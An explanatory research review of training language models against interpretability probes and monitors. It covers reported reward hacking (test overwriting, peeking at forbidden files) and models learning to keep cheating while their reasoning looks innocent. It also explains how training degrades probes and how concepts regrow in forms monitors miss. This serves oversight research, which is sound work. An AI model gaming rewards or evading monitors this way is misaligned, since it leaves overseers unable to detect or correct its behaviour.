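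Refitting a probe requires fresh activations with correct labels. People or a text classifier can provide these labels for harmfulness, but they may be unable to for deception. Developers want a deception probe partly because they cannot recognize every deceptive answer from its text. If the labels miss new ways the policy deceives, the refitted probe will probably miss them too.

Wehner and Fritz (2025), in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, examined refitting on Gemma-3-1B, a small model without alignment training. For DPO, they generated five replies to each toxic comment with the original model and used a probe to select the least and most toxic as a pair. For ordinary fine-tuning on toxic comments, they added the probe's score to the loss and let gradients flow through the probe into the policy's activations. The table shows the share of toxic replies after training and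 the AUROC of different probes. Held-out probes were fitted before training but never used in it.

| Training method | Toxic replies | Original probes | Held-out probes | Refitted probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, pairs chosen by a text classifier | 11% | – | 0.866 | 0.770 |
| DPO, pairs chosen by one probe | 14% | 0.977 | 0.938 | 0.926 |
| DPO, pairs chosen by ten probes | 15% | 0.987 | 0.994 | 0.992 |
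| Fine-tuning without a probe penalty | 38% | 0.974 | 0.957 | 0.958 |
| Fine-tuning with a probe penalty | 35% | 0.942–0.958 | 0.943–0.947 | 0.957–0.973 |

The fine-tuning runs fit the argument for reading the model being trained. Training against the original probes weakened them a little, and probes refitted afterwards detected toxicity about as well as probes refitted after training without the penalty. But the penalty had little effect on behaviour. The drop from 38% to 35% amounts to three replies in a test of 100 prompts.

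The DPO runs reduced toxicity far more, from 23% before training, but they do not support live reading. The probes scored the original model's replies once, before training, so the original model was effectively a frozen reader. Refitting also failed to restore detection after DPO with the text classifier, and the refitted probes did worse there than the held-out ones. Wehner and Fritz ran each condition with one seed and warn that the results are noisy, so even the larger differences between probes may not replicate.

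### A probe penalty against reward hacking

Reinforcement learning is a harder test of a live reader because the policy keeps writing new answers, some of which the probe will misjudge. In December 2025, Wong, Engels and Nanda published *Steering RL Training*, a benchmark of defences against reward hacking. It used an early version of their programming task with the test-overwriting loophole. When trained without a defence, Qwen3-4B exploited the loophole in about 79% of its test answers.

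A linear probe was right only about 80% of the time during training, yet when the trainer penalized every answer the probe flagged, none of three runs learned to hack. Each produced at most three hacks among roughly 51,000 answers. The team compared this with a monitor that used the true labels, with some flipped to lower its accuracy to 90%. One of its three runs learned to hack, and the average hacking rate was 15%.

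The reward arithmetic suggests how the less accurate monitor could win. A passing answer earned 3.5 points, including 0.5 for correct formatting, and the penalty was 3. A hack therefore earned 0.5 if the monitor caught it and 3.5 if it didn't. With a monitor that catches 90% of hacks, the average is

$$0.9 \times 0.5 + 0.1 \times 3.5 = 0.8,$$

which is more than the 0.5 that most failed answers earned. Accuracy counts false alarms and missed hacks equally, but only the missed hacks make cheating pay. A probe with many false alarms and very few misses could have a lower accuracy and still give better protection. *Steering RL Training* offers another possible explanation, that the probe also detected early signs of hacking.

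This result may not count as a success for live reading, because the post does not state whether the original model or the current policy computed the activations that the probe scored during reinforcement learning. The team fitted the probe on the original model's activations, using answers written by models that had already learned to hack, and no gradient passed through the probe's score during training.

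However, in one of three runs where the trainer discarded flagged answers instead of penalizing them, the policy learned to hack. The probe's accuracy dropped sharply, and it flagged more than half of all answers, so the hacks it missed made up a large share of the answers left for training. Across the runs that ended in hacking, with either a probe or a language model as the monitor, the monitor's accuracy fell by about 16 percentage points between the start and end of training.

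The follow-up by Wong and colleagues used ten seeds, trained for twice as long, and explicitly applied the probe to the current policy, which they consider the most realistic arrangement for large-scale training. They trained their standard probe on examples of deception and sycophancy in unrelated tasks. When they used this probe as a penalty, the policy learned to hack in most runs. Monitors with random errors and 70% or 90% accuracy did as well as the probe or better, which reverses the earlier ranking.

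The difference may come from the probe's training data. The 2025 probe was trained on answers that exploited the tests, and when Wong and colleagues fitted a probe on similar answers from three runs that had learned to hack, it did far better. When they repeated those runs with the probe in place, none learned to hack. The probe also suppressed hacking in seven runs with new seeds, but its readings drifted. By the end of the new runs, its average score on the policy's activations was 0.32 lower, on a scale from 0 to 1, than its score on the original model's activations for the same answers.

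None of this matters much if the hack is visible in the output, as *linear probes add little for verifiable reward hacking* found with a half-billion-parameter model whose hack was to copy a value from the prompt.

### Reading the difference between two models

Wong and colleagues measured this drift by comparing the trained model with the original. Such a comparison can also show what training changed, even on texts unrelated to the training data.

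*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) applies this idea to models trained on a narrow subject. Its method takes 10,000 ordinary texts and runs each through the original model and the fine-tuned one. At the middle layer, it subtracts one model's activation from the other's and averages over the texts:

$$\bar\delta_j = \mathbb{E}_x\left[h_j^{\text{fine-tuned}}(x) - h_j^{\text{original}}(x)\right].$$

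Here $j$ is a token's position in the text, and the method uses only the first five positions. To interpret each average difference, the researchers translated it into words that the model associates with it. They also added the difference to the fine-tuned model's activations as it generated text, which made the output more like the model's training data.

One of the models, a version of Qwen 2.5 7B, had learned a preference for cats from training only on sequences of numbers. The words recovered from its activation differences included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty". For a model trained on risky financial advice, they included "stocks" and "investments". The researchers then gave the results to an AI agent and asked it to work out what each model had learned. This agent was more than twice as good at identifying the general purpose of the training as agents that could only talk to the models,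 and over 30 times better at identifying specific details. The tests covered 33 fine-tuned models with 1 to 32 billion parameters.

This is the strongest evidence that changed weights hold information a frozen copy lacks. The frozen copy computes the same activations for these texts before and after training, so no probe on it could recover the subject of the training from them. A developer who wants this information has to read the model being trained and keep the frozen copy as a baseline to show what changed.

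The evidence comes from unusually favourable cases. The traces seem to arise because all the training examples share a theme, which the model carries over to unrelated text. Mixing ordinary text into the training data mostly removed them. The paper warns that narrowly trained models may be poor stand-ins for models with broader training, such as the chat training that commercial models receive. Finding the subject of the training is also not the same as finding a fault, since a developer usually knows the subject already and wants to know what else the model has learned.

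A monitor can also compare the weights directly. *Watch the Weights* (2025) uses the difference between a model's original and fine-tuned weights to look for hidden capabilities and risks without access to the training data. When the policy uses LoRA, the adapter already holds this difference, and a monitor that reads only the frozen base misses it.

*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* examines models after training, when its readings can no longer influence the weights. A developer could also log activation differences throughout a run without influencing the weights, as long as the optimizer receives no score based on them. If the developer penalized the differences, training might reduce the visible trace while preserving the behaviour behind it.

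## The case for keeping internal readings out of training

A developer who penalizes activation differences can no longer trust them as a record of what training changed. Some AI safety researchers apply this reasoning to every internal reading. They consider the choice between reading a frozen copy and reading the live policy secondary, because a monitor used to train a model can't then provide independent evidence about it.

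### Yudkowsky's argument and Mowshowitz's rule

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, made the argument in *AGI Ruin* (2022), his list of reasons to expect advanced AI to be lethal. He wrote that training against a detector of unaligned thoughts partly favours more aligned thoughts and partly unaligned thoughts that are harder to detect. In his words, "optimizing against an interpreted thought optimizes against interpretability."

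Training can lower a detector's score either by making the policy produce fewer bad answers or by making the detector miss more of them, and the score alone is not enough to tell which happened. Suppose a probe flags 200 of 1,000 answers before training and 20 of 1,000 afterwards. The policy may now write only about 20 bad answers, or it may still write 200, of which the probe misses 180.

*The Most Forbidden Technique* (Mowshowitz, 2025) turned the argument into a rule. A model produces an output X by some method M, and developers study M with an interpretability technique T. Under this rule, they may train on X but never on M or T, because T is how they detect misbehavior. The essay responds to OpenAI experiments on chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before its answer. Penalizing signs of cheating in that reasoning helped at first, but with more training the model kept cheating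 while its reasoning looked innocent.

Detaching the score would not satisfy Mowshowitz. He quotes a parable by the researcher davidad in which Frog blocks all gradients from the chain of thought and Toad answers that selection pressure remains. For Mowshowitz, that pressure includes any use of the monitor's findings that affects any language model, even fixing a training task after the monitor has exposed a loophole in it. The OpenAI researchers had raised that possibility themselves, though they expected the effect to be very slight and had found no evidence of it. Mowshowitz also does not think that repeatedly changing the monitor during training would help.

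A frozen reader fits this rule awkwardly. If it reads only the final answer, its score depends on X alone, so the developer never trains on M. But the probe is still an instance of T. Mowshowitz's reason for the rule is a better guide here than its wording. Training on the probe's score deprives developers of a check if they planned to judge the finished model with that probe, but they may lose little if they have other ways to judge it.

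### What a passing score is worth

*Validating against a misalignment detector is very different to training against one* (MacDermott, 2025) gives a numerical example of this loss. In the example, developers have a long list of training methods, 10% of which produce an aligned model, and a test that 90% of aligned models pass and 90% of misaligned models fail.

If the developers train 100 models without using the test, 10 will be aligned, and 9 of those will pass. Nine of the 90 misaligned models will also pass. Half of the models that pass are therefore aligned, so developers who discard each failure and try another method will end up with an aligned model half the time, after five or six training runs on average.

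The alternative is to add the test to the loss. MacDermott assumes that any misaligned model that fails the test has weights very close to those of a misaligned model that passes. Training can then turn failures into passes without making anything aligned, and he expects the chance of alignment to stay at about 10%. He presents this figure as a judgment about the path gradient descent would take, whereas the 50% follows from Bayes' rule:

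$$\frac{P(\text{aligned}\mid\text{pass})}{P(\text{misaligned}\mid\text{pass})} = \frac{P(\text{aligned})}{P(\text{misaligned})}\times\frac{P(\text{pass}\mid\text{aligned})}{P(\text{pass}\mid\text{misaligned})}.$$

The last fraction, the likelihood ratio, measures how much a pass changes the odds. It is 0.9/0.1 = 9 when the developers keep the test out of training. If they train until nearly every model passes, the ratio falls to about 1, and a pass barely changes the odds.

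A frozen probe could improve the odds of alignment before the test, because it rules out models that pass only by shifting their activations. Training against it might then produce good models more than 10% of the time. But it doesn't restore the likelihood ratio, because a policy rewarded by a frozen probe will tend to score well on it whether the policy has learned the intended behaviour or learned to write texts that the probe misjudges. The probe therefore cannot verify the result, even though the parameters it reads from stayed fixed. RLFR needed Gemini's grades for the same reason.

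Discarding failed models is also a form of selection, but a weak one. The developers in MacDermott's scheme use five or six verdicts, while a single RLFR run rewarded almost twelve million interventions. The scheme helps only if some training methods work and others don't, as MacDermott agreed in reply to a commenter. It also helps little if the test is weak. If 1% of models are aligned, and aligned models are only twice as likely as misaligned ones to pass, then passing raises the chance that a model is aligned to about 2%.

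*When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, a reply to MacDermott, questions the sharp distinction between training and validation. Ordinary training objectives already include many imperfect measures of alignment, so developers have to decide which to train on and which to keep for validation.

### Kokotajlo's narrower rule

Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who formerly worked at OpenAI, has proposed a rule that developers must keep some measure of alignment for validation and not train on it or anything remotely similar. Under this rule, a developer may train on outputs, written reasoning or activations, provided that a sufficiently different measure remains for validation.

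MacDermott's example shows why the check has to be different from the probe used in training. Suppose the developers train 100 models until all of them pass probe A, and 10 are aligned. They then apply probe B, which they have kept out of training.

| How B performs on models trained to pass A | Aligned models that pass B | Misaligned models that pass B | Chance that a passing model is aligned |
|---|---|---|---|
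| B still catches 90% of misaligned models | 9 of 10 | 9 of 90 | 50% |
| B catches only half of them | 9 of 10 | 45 of 90 | 17% |
| B passes every model that A passes | 10 of 10 | 90 of 90 | 10% |

If a developer trains with a probe that reads a frozen copy of the model, applying the same probe to the finished policy is a poor final test. The probe's weights and training examples are unchanged, so it will probably repeat many of its earlier mistakes. A new probe fitted to the policy's activations is better, especially if its labels come from another source. Training did not reward the policy for hiding information from this new probe, which is an argument for reading the frozen copy during training and saving readings of the policy itself for the final test. But if both probes learned from a grader that labels a common myth as true, both may classify it as true.

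Developers also have to keep the reserved measure out of training in practice. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes a failure to do this with written reasoning. Redwood Research warns that misleading reasoning could make deliberate misbehaviour look accidental, and that later models could partly inherit the concealment if developers use the affected models to start their training. It adds that Anthropic's risk report did not rely much on checking the reasoning. Freezing the reserved probe's weights does not prevent this kind of mistake, because someone can still add the probe's score to the reward.

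### Nanda's reply

Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind and co-wrote the reward-hacking study with Wong and Engels, called the critics' objection an "isolated demand for rigor" in *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* (2026). All training optimizes an imperfect proxy for the behaviour developers want, and Nanda sees no reason in principle to allow proxies based on outputs but not ones based on internals. Internals may even be better than outputs for answering some questions, such as whether a model behaved well only because it detected that it was being watched.

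A commenter on the post noted that developers have long trained chat models with reward models, which resemble probes because they are language models with a linear readout on their final activations. The commenter saw no sign that this training had damaged interpretability. A reward model is also close to a frozen reader, since it is normally separate from the policy and fixed during reinforcement learning. The precedent is weaker as evidence about lie detectors, because developers build reward models to supply rewards and do not rely on them as a final check for deception.

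This reasoning, applied consistently, can also lead to a stricter rule. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* (2026) reports that John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, objects even to training on human ratings of outputs. He argues that such training rewards bad behaviour that looks good, and that it makes the remaining problems harder to find.

In a comment on Nanda's post, Bronson Schoen defended treating internals differently from outputs. He argued that a developer who trains on behaviour can still check the model's written reasoning, and one who trains on the reasoning can still check its internals. If signs of bad behaviour disappear after training on internals, the internals may have become misleading, and the developer has no earlier stage to check. Nanda replied that internals can be checked in many ways. If linear probes stop working, nonlinear probes may still work, as may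 activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations. He also questioned how much developers would lose, since he knew of no lie detector he trusted.

Nanda worries more about probes that developers refit regularly, say every 100 steps. If training moves a concept to a direction that a fixed probe doesn't read, a new probe can probably find it afterwards. If developers refit the probe each time this happens, training may eventually favour representations that no such probe can read. Nanda concedes that refitting would probably also make the training more effective. A commenter objected that after one linear shift gets past the probe, training may simply keep producing linear shifts. Nanda answered that repeated refitting puts far more pressure on the model's readability.

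Libon and colleagues' experiments give some evidence against this fear, since a newly fitted linear probe could still detect harmfulness after training with updated probes. The models were small, and longer training could give a different result. Developers who use a frozen reader have less need to refit the probe, but would still have to if the policy began to write bad answers of a kind the probe had not learned to detect.

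### The dispute over Goodfire

In February 2026, Goodfire's essay on intentional design acknowledged that training with interpretability tools conflicts with using them as an independent check. McGrath proposed training with sparse autoencoders and similar tools and reserving activation oracles and automated interpretability agents for testing. But he noted that the most successful tools share an assumption about how networks represent concepts, so a model that violates it could escape several of them at once. He was more hopeful about activation oracles because they can recognize a wider range of representations.

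The forum thread *Goodfire and training on interpretability* (2026) opened with the charge that Goodfire was using the forbidden technique. The questioner wondered whether its method was an exception, because it sorts each update into labelled components and chooses among them instead of penalizing bad thoughts. One participant answered that this would help only if developers could correctly interpret every component, because otherwise the pressure would move to the parts they did not understand. Another compared the plan to a clever design for a perpetual motion machine. Byrnes gave no opinion on Goodfire, but his reply grew into *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training*.

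Other critics worried about who would buy the technology. One, commenting on Nanda's post, thought the plan was to sell frontier AI companies help with training on model internals, and opposed it because those companies needed interpretability as a held-out test. Nanda doubted that this was the plan. He counted about five possible customers and guessed that none would pay more than $25 million for work it could reproduce itself. The critic was relieved but wanted to see who the customers would be.

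McGrath also thought such customers were unlikely, though he did not rule them out. He wrote that Goodfire might want to sell them monitoring for finished models, or a training method if one ever met a high enough standard of safety. One critic welcomed his answers and supported research on how much training damages interpretability tools, but did not think a company with a commercial interest was best placed to do it.

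Schoen expects AI companies to adopt any useful method unless someone has already shown that it teaches models to hide misbehaviour, and he thinks the burden of proof should be reversed. Nanda thought outside researchers could easily test whether a method has that effect. He would also want them to show that the method had failed at its purpose, or that the tool it damaged was useful.

In mid-2026 Goodfire announced a private test version of Silico, a platform for training language models, and demonstrated it by reproducing RLFR. People on social media again accused it of using the forbidden technique. That charge is only partly fair to the original RLFR experiment. Prasad and colleagues judged the result by Gemini's grades rather than by the probes, but that check was not independent enough to fully meet Kokotajlo's standard.

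### How separate the monitors are, and what is easier to learn

Much of the disagreement depends on how often two monitors fail together, which researchers have barely measured. In Wehner and Fritz's fine-tuning runs, held-out probes seemed to share some of the damage done to the probes used in training, but the differences are small enough to be noise. It would be more informative to take models with known faults, train them against one detection method, and measure how much worse the other methods become at finding the remaining faults.

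Developers may also want to train against their most independent monitors, because these are harder to fool together. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* cites an Anthropic experiment in which a model learned to insert hidden flaws into code. When the model trained against only a monitor of its code or only a monitor of its reasoning, it used its reasoning to get past that monitor. When it trained against both, reasoning no longer helped it succeed. But a developer who trains against both monitors can no longer use either as a check kept out of training.

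The sides also disagree about what a policy will learn when trained against a monitor. Nanda expects gradient descent to favour whatever is easiest to learn, so a monitor need not be unbeatable if good behaviour earns a similar reward to evasion and is easier to learn. Mowshowitz agrees that evasion is harder to find, but expects the model to find it if training continues. In his account, the model first gets caught, then stops cheating, and learns to fool the monitor only after much more training. McGrath, however, reports in Goodfire's essay that RLFR held up through billions of tokens of reinforcement learning.

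A frozen reader makes evasion harder, but how much harder depends on the task. A model can often avoid inventing facts by admitting that it doesn't know, but on a programming problem it cannot solve, cheating may be the only way to earn the task reward. The training probe also cannot show when a policy has moved from honest behaviour to evasion, since it gives low scores to both. To know when to stop training, the developer needs a monitor that the policy has not trained against.

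## Whether a probe is damaged by gradients or by a changing model

A probe used in training may perform poorly on the finished policy because gradients flowed through its score, or because training changed the policy's activations in other ways. Detaching the score or freezing the reader stops those gradients, but the policy's activations can still change.

If gradients cause most of the damage, a developer who wants the probe to work on the finished policy may gain little more from a frozen reader than from detaching. Fel and colleagues compared these arrangements most directly, on a number puzzle that gives the policy an incentive to cheat and on requests for harmful answers.

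### Five levels of monitoring

Whether a concept is still readable after training depends on how much of the original monitor a developer may replace. Fel and colleagues distinguish five levels.

| Level | What the developer may replace | What a good result shows |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing | The original probe still works on the trained policy |
| 2 | The probe's weights | A linear probe can still find the concept at the same layer |
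| 3 | The type of probe as well | The layer still holds the concept, perhaps in nonlinear form |
| 4 | The layer as well | The concept is readable somewhere in the policy |
| 5 | The model as well | Another model can detect the concept in the input or output |

In their sycophancy experiment, the AUROC of the original direction fell from 0.981 to 0.931, while a refitted linear probe stayed perfect. The higher levels mattered in a test on bird images, where the team applied LEACE at layer 9 of a vision model that was still training. LEACE hides a concept from linear probes by making the average activation the same with and without it. Afterwards, the original direction (0.44) and a refitted linear probe (0.59) were close to chance at detecting the background, but a nonlinear probe at the same layer scored above 0.98. Linear probes worked again two layers later.

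A frozen reader that scores the policy's text is a level-five monitor, so its guarantee does not cover level one. Level one matters in practice because refitting a probe requires labelled examples and a reason to suspect the old one. Until someone refits it, a probe that fails at level one gives wrong readings even if the concept is readable at level two.

### A forbidden file in a number puzzle

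For the cheating test, Fel and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B with GRPO on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. The prompt gave an interval containing the target and told the model not to open a file that held the target itself. The model could manage without the file because the target was always the lowest number in the interval, but it had to discover this pattern. A solution on attempt $n$ earned $0.8 + 0.2/n$, and a failure earned nothing. The model could therefore earn the full reward of 1 either by opening the file or by learning the pattern.

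The team penalized peeking using a direction in the model's activations at layer 19. One version of the direction was a probe fitted on the base model's activations at the points where it began a forbidden or permitted file access. Another was a difference of means, the average activation on prepared cheating solutions to software tasks minus the average on honest ones. Each episode's score was the highest reading at any token. The trainer then standardized the scores within each group of 32 episodes (subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation) and subtracted up to 0.4 times each standardized score from that episode's reward.

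Suppose the model peeks in 8 of the 32 episodes, and those episodes have a reading of 1 while the other 24 have a reading of 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so the standardized scores are 1.73 and −0.58. If the model peeks and solves the puzzle on the first attempt, its final reward is $1 - 0.4 \times 1.73 \approx 0.31$. If it solves the puzzle in two attempts without peeking, its final reward is $0.9 + 0.4 \times 0.58 \approx 1.13$.

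Standardizing also protects a live reader from one kind of drift. If all activations shift by the same amount, all readings change equally and the standardized scores don't change. With a fixed probe, the same shift can change the loss in *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability*, because that loss compares each score with a set cutoff.

Without a penalty, the share of episodes that peeked rose from about 15% to 100% within ten updates, and honest solving fell to zero. Using a random direction did not help. Discarding the episodes that peeked worked in only one of three runs. The attached live score, the detached live score and the frozen reader all suppressed peeking within about ten updates, and the policies then solved 96% to 98% of the puzzles honestly.

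The original probe, by contrast, lost accuracy. Every ten updates, the team ran held-out episodes written by the base model through the policy and applied the probe to the resulting activations. Because these texts never changed, any loss of accuracy had to come from changes in the policy's activations. The probe's balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on forbidden and on permitted file accesses, started at 0.98, where chance is 0.5. After 150 updates, it was 0.57 with the attached score and 0.87 to 0.90 with the detached live score or the frozen reader. A refitted probe reached 0.97 to 0.98 at every checkpoint, so even the attached score had not hidden the concept from a new linear probe.

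These figures are averages over three seeds. Balanced accuracy depends on the probe's cutoff, so part of the fall to 0.57 could come from scores shifting without changing order.

The frozen reader's advantage appeared only in a second game, chess. The team tested the trained policies on 512 puzzles without further training, again with a forbidden file that held the answer. The base model peeked at the file in 30% of episodes and solved 26% honestly. After ordinary training on Countdown, it peeked in 99% and solved 1% honestly. None of the policies trained with a penalty peeked in more than 0.4% of episodes. They solved 71% honestly with the frozen reader and 48% to 60% with the live ones.

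The gap between the frozen reader and the best live one is weak evidence for freezing. It is no larger than the spread among the live readers. Fel and colleagues also say they scored on a frozen base model, but the reader they name is Qwen3.6-35B, which cannot be a copy of a policy with 9 billion parameters. That model had its own direction for cheating and may simply have recognized cheating better. A fair test would compare a live reader with a frozen copy of the same 9-billion-parameter model.

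### Harmful answers with a live or a frozen reader

The harmlessness experiment comes closer to that test, because its frozen reader was a copy of the policy from before training. Fel and colleagues used Mistral-7B-Instruct and a version of Llama-3-8B-Instruct with its refusals removed, both of which mostly comply with harmful requests. They trained adapters for 50 updates of 32 harmful prompts each, with a KL penalty that kept the policy near its starting point. They used no other task reward.

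One arrangement was the method of Libon and colleagues, which uses an attached score from a live reader. For a token with probe score $s_t$, the loss is

$$\max(0,\; 1 + s_t),$$

so the optimizer pushes the activation until the score is below −1. The team refitted the probe after every update.

The other arrangements used a detached score, the projection of each activation onto the difference of means between harmful and safe answers. Each token was charged with the harm from that point on,

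$$G_t = \sum_{k \ge 0} \gamma^k s_{t+k},$$

where the discount $\gamma$ makes distant tokens count for less. A plain policy-gradient method then made costly text rarer. The reader was either the current policy, with the direction recomputed after every update, or the frozen copy.

The table shows the checkpoint the team selected for each arrangement. Harmfulness is scored from 0 to 1 on ClearHarm, a set of harmful requests that the team did not use to select checkpoints. In the harder version, the answer already begins with a few compliant words. Utility is the average score on general benchmarks relative to the base model.

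| Policy and reader | Harmfulness | With compliant opening | Safe prompts refused | Utility | Original probe's AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, before training | 0.73 | 0.77 | 2% | 1.00 | 0.87 |
| Mistral, live, attached | 0.21 | 0.22 | 2% | 0.97 | 0.64 |
| Mistral, live, detached | 0.01 | 0.07 | 20% | 0.98 | 0.84 |
| Mistral, frozen | 0.01 | 0.02 | 20% | 0.98 | 0.84 |
| Llama, before training | 0.72 | 0.76 | 2% | 1.00 | 0.87 |
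| Llama, live, attached | 0.30 | 0.26 | 10% | 0.96 | 0.52 |
| Llama, live, detached | 0.02 | 0.03 | 20% | 1.01 | 0.85 |
| Llama, frozen | 0.03 | 0.03 | 14% | 1.04 | 0.85 |

The detached live reader and the frozen reader are almost indistinguishable. With either reader, the original probe's AUROC after training was 0.84 on Mistral and 0.85 on Llama, and the harmfulness scores differ by at most 0.05. On safe prompts kept out of the selection, freezing seems to have reduced refusals on Llama (19% against 27%) but increased them on Mistral (33% against 28%).

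Both detached arrangements refused many more safe prompts than the attached one, partly because of how the team selected checkpoints. For each arrangement, they took the least harmful checkpoint that kept 95% of its utility and answered at least 80% of the safe prompts. Three of the four detached policies answered exactly 80%, so with a stricter limit the team would have selected checkpoints that refuse less and perhaps do more harm.

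The choice of direction accounts for much of the detached methods' lower harmfulness. Freezing does not explain it, and detaching may not either. The attached method used a probe fitted to separate harmful from safe answers, while the detached ones used a difference of means. The team also searched over more settings for the detached rewards. When it compared directions on the same frozen copy, the difference of means gave harmfulness scores of 0.04 on Mistral and 0.02 on Llama for requests with a compliant opening, while the probes gave 0.31 to 0.32 on Mistral and 0.32 to 0.44 on Llama.

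### Testing the gradient by itself

It is easier to tell what damaged the original probe. In matched runs of 50 updates, an attached score lowered its AUROC from 0.87 to between 0.58 and 0.64, whether the training probe was fixed or refitted after each update. With a detached reward from the same probe, the AUROC stayed between 0.84 and 0.86, and without any penalty on harm it stayed at 0.87. AUROC doesn't depend on the cutoff, so the attached score changed how the probe ranks answers as well as where its scores lie.

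A further control added the gradient to a run that lacked it. The original run used a loss computed with the frozen copy, whose gradient could reach the policy only through the probabilities of the tokens it wrote. The control added an attached penalty from the initial probe on the policy's own activations. The original probe's AUROC fell by 0.15, to 0.67, on Mistral and by 0.10, to 0.74, on Llama. The added penalty also increased the total pressure on the policy, so the control does not perfectly isolate the gradient's effect, but the matched runs, which used the same probe with and without a gradient, support the same conclusion.

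The team ran each harmlessness setting with one seed, but the result holds across penalty strengths. The original probe ended between 0.52 and 0.74 at every strength of the attached loss the team tried, and between 0.81 and 0.86 with the frozen reader.

A developer also could not avoid the damage by keeping original probes for several layers. The attached penalty acted at layer 19, but its gradient also passed back through the layers below, and the original probes lost accuracy from about layer 6 onward. Refitting worked much better, with a new linear probe reaching 0.84 to 0.86 on the policies trained with the attached score. Libon and colleagues found a similar recovery when they trained a larger model, Qwen3-14B, against probes for dishonesty.

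### Why a turned direction need not break a probe

How far a concept's direction has turned can be a misleading measure of damage to a probe. In the harmlessness runs, the difference of means turned by up to 62° on Mistral and 58° on Llama under the attached score. But it also turned by about 50° on Mistral when the reader was frozen, even though the original probe kept an AUROC of 0.84 in that case.

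A probe can still work after training changes the direction of the difference between average harmful and benign activations. Suppose each activation has two numbers and the probe uses only the first, with $w = (1, 0)$. Before training, the average harmful activation differs from the average benign one by $(2, 0)$. After training, the difference is $(2, 2.4)$. Its direction has turned by 50°, but the gap along the first number is still 2, so the probe ranks answers as well as before if the spread within each group along that number is unchanged. If the difference had become $(0.5, 0.6)$ instead, the angle would be the same, but the gap would be a quarter of its original size.

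The direction in which activations move with a concept is also not, in general, the best direction for detecting it. Fel and colleagues write the best linear detector as

$$w^{*} \propto \Sigma^{-1} v,$$

where $v$ is the direction of movement and $\Sigma$ the covariance matrix of the activations. Multiplying by $\Sigma^{-1}$ gives less weight to directions in which the activations vary a lot for other reasons. The two directions coincide only in special cases, for instance when the activations vary equally in every direction.

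In the Countdown runs, the angle between the original probe and a refitted one was about 58° with the attached score and 41° to 49° with the others. Balanced accuracy differed much more, at 0.57 with the attached score and 0.87 to 0.90 with the others.

Other researchers have also found large rotations. *Beyond Fixed Directions* (2026) extracted a direction that separates reasoning from memorization before and after GRPO. The two directions had an average cosine similarity of about 0.45, an angle of about 63°. *What Does Animal Re-Identification Learn?* (2026) fine-tuned a vision model to recognize individual animals and compared probes for the animals' sex before and after. The cosine similarity fell from about 0.95 in the first layer to 0.25 in the last. To check whether the probes had failed, the researchers applied each model's probes to the other model. They concluded that fine-tuning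 had preserved the concept through most of the network and reshaped it near the output.

The opposite mistake is to trust a monitor because the activations have hardly moved. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) found that raw activations kept a cosine similarity above 0.96 with the originals during ordinary fine-tuning. But when the same activations were passed through a sparse autoencoder trained on the original model, the similarity between the resulting features fell as low as 0.557. A developer who monitors such features may therefore see large changes even when the raw activations barely move. The reliable check is to run the monitor on labelled examples.

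### Why a blocked concept grows back

Fel and colleagues also explain mathematically why blocking one direction may not keep a model from using a concept. Their model has two linear layers. The input $x$ contains features that the model should use and one feature $x_u$ that it should not. The network computes

$$z = Wx, \qquad h = Pz, \qquad \hat y = w^{\top} h, \qquad P = I - aa^{\top}.$$

The unit vector $a$ is the direction that carries $x_u$ when the block begins, and the fixed matrix $P$ removes the activations' component along $a$. This corresponds to an infinitely strong penalty on that component.

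Let $W_u$ be the column of $W$ that determines how $x_u$ enters the activation, and let $\delta = \hat y - y$ be the error on an example. With a squared loss, gradient descent changes the column at the rate

$$\dot W_u = -(Pw)\,\mathbb{E}[\delta\, x_u].$$

The vector $Pw$ is the part of the output layer that still works after the block. The expectation measures whether the model's errors depend on the missing feature. The right-hand side doesn't require the feature to have returned already, so regrowth starts with the first step. Regrowth happens entirely outside the blocked direction because $P$ removes that direction from $w$.

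For example, let $y = x_c + x_u$, where the wanted feature $x_c$ and the unwanted feature $x_u$ are independent with mean 0 and variance 1. The trained network has $z = (x_c, x_u)$ and $w = (1, 1)$. Blocking the second coordinate leaves the output $\hat y = x_c$ and the error $\delta = -x_u$, so $\mathbb{E}[\delta x_u] = -1$ and $Pw = (1, 0)$. The column $W_u$, which was $(0, 1)$, changes at the rate $(1, 0)$. After a step of size 0.1 it is $(0.1, 1)$, so the first coordinate, which carried only the wanted feature, also carries some of the unwanted one, and the output is $x_c + 0.1x_u$.

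A probe on the old direction would miss this, while a refitted linear probe could find it. But blocking the new direction would also remove part of $x_c$, since the two features now share that direction.

How much of the concept has returned depends on when training stops. If the wanted features can predict 90% of the variance of the unwanted one, the model first recovers quickly by relying more on the wanted features, and only later shifts back to the unwanted one. In a simplified version of the model, stopping at the best moment leaves about 2% of the extra error caused by the block, with the unwanted feature at 53% of its old weight. If the features were unrelated, the same recovery would return the unwanted feature to 86% of its old weight. A short run can therefore make a block look more durable than it is.

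In this theory, the task drives the regrowth, so the rate of regrowth is zero if the model's errors do not depend on the blocked feature. That fits Countdown, where peeking helps the policy earn the task reward. It fits the harmlessness runs less well, because they had no task reward and only the KL penalty favoured the old behaviour. The gradient through the probe is enough to explain the damage in those runs, since it acts directly on the activations the probe reads.

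### How frequent refitting can produce a nonlinear code

Since the concept comes back in a new linear direction, an obvious remedy is to find that direction and block it too. Fel and colleagues tried this in a small network with a ReLU layer below the block and another above it. A model could reach an accuracy of 0.806 using the unwanted feature and 0.652 without it.

| | Refitting every 20 steps or more | Refitting every 10 steps or fewer |
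|---|---|---|
| Share of the feature's variance a linear probe recovers | 0.90–0.93 | at most 0.014 |
| Accuracy just after a new block | about 0.50 | 0.80 |

With slow refitting, the feature returned in linear form each time, and each new block also removed some of the wanted features. With fast refitting, the linear probe found almost nothing, but the model was still using the feature. Accuracy stayed close to the maximum, and a nonlinear probe recovered 99% of the feature's variance.

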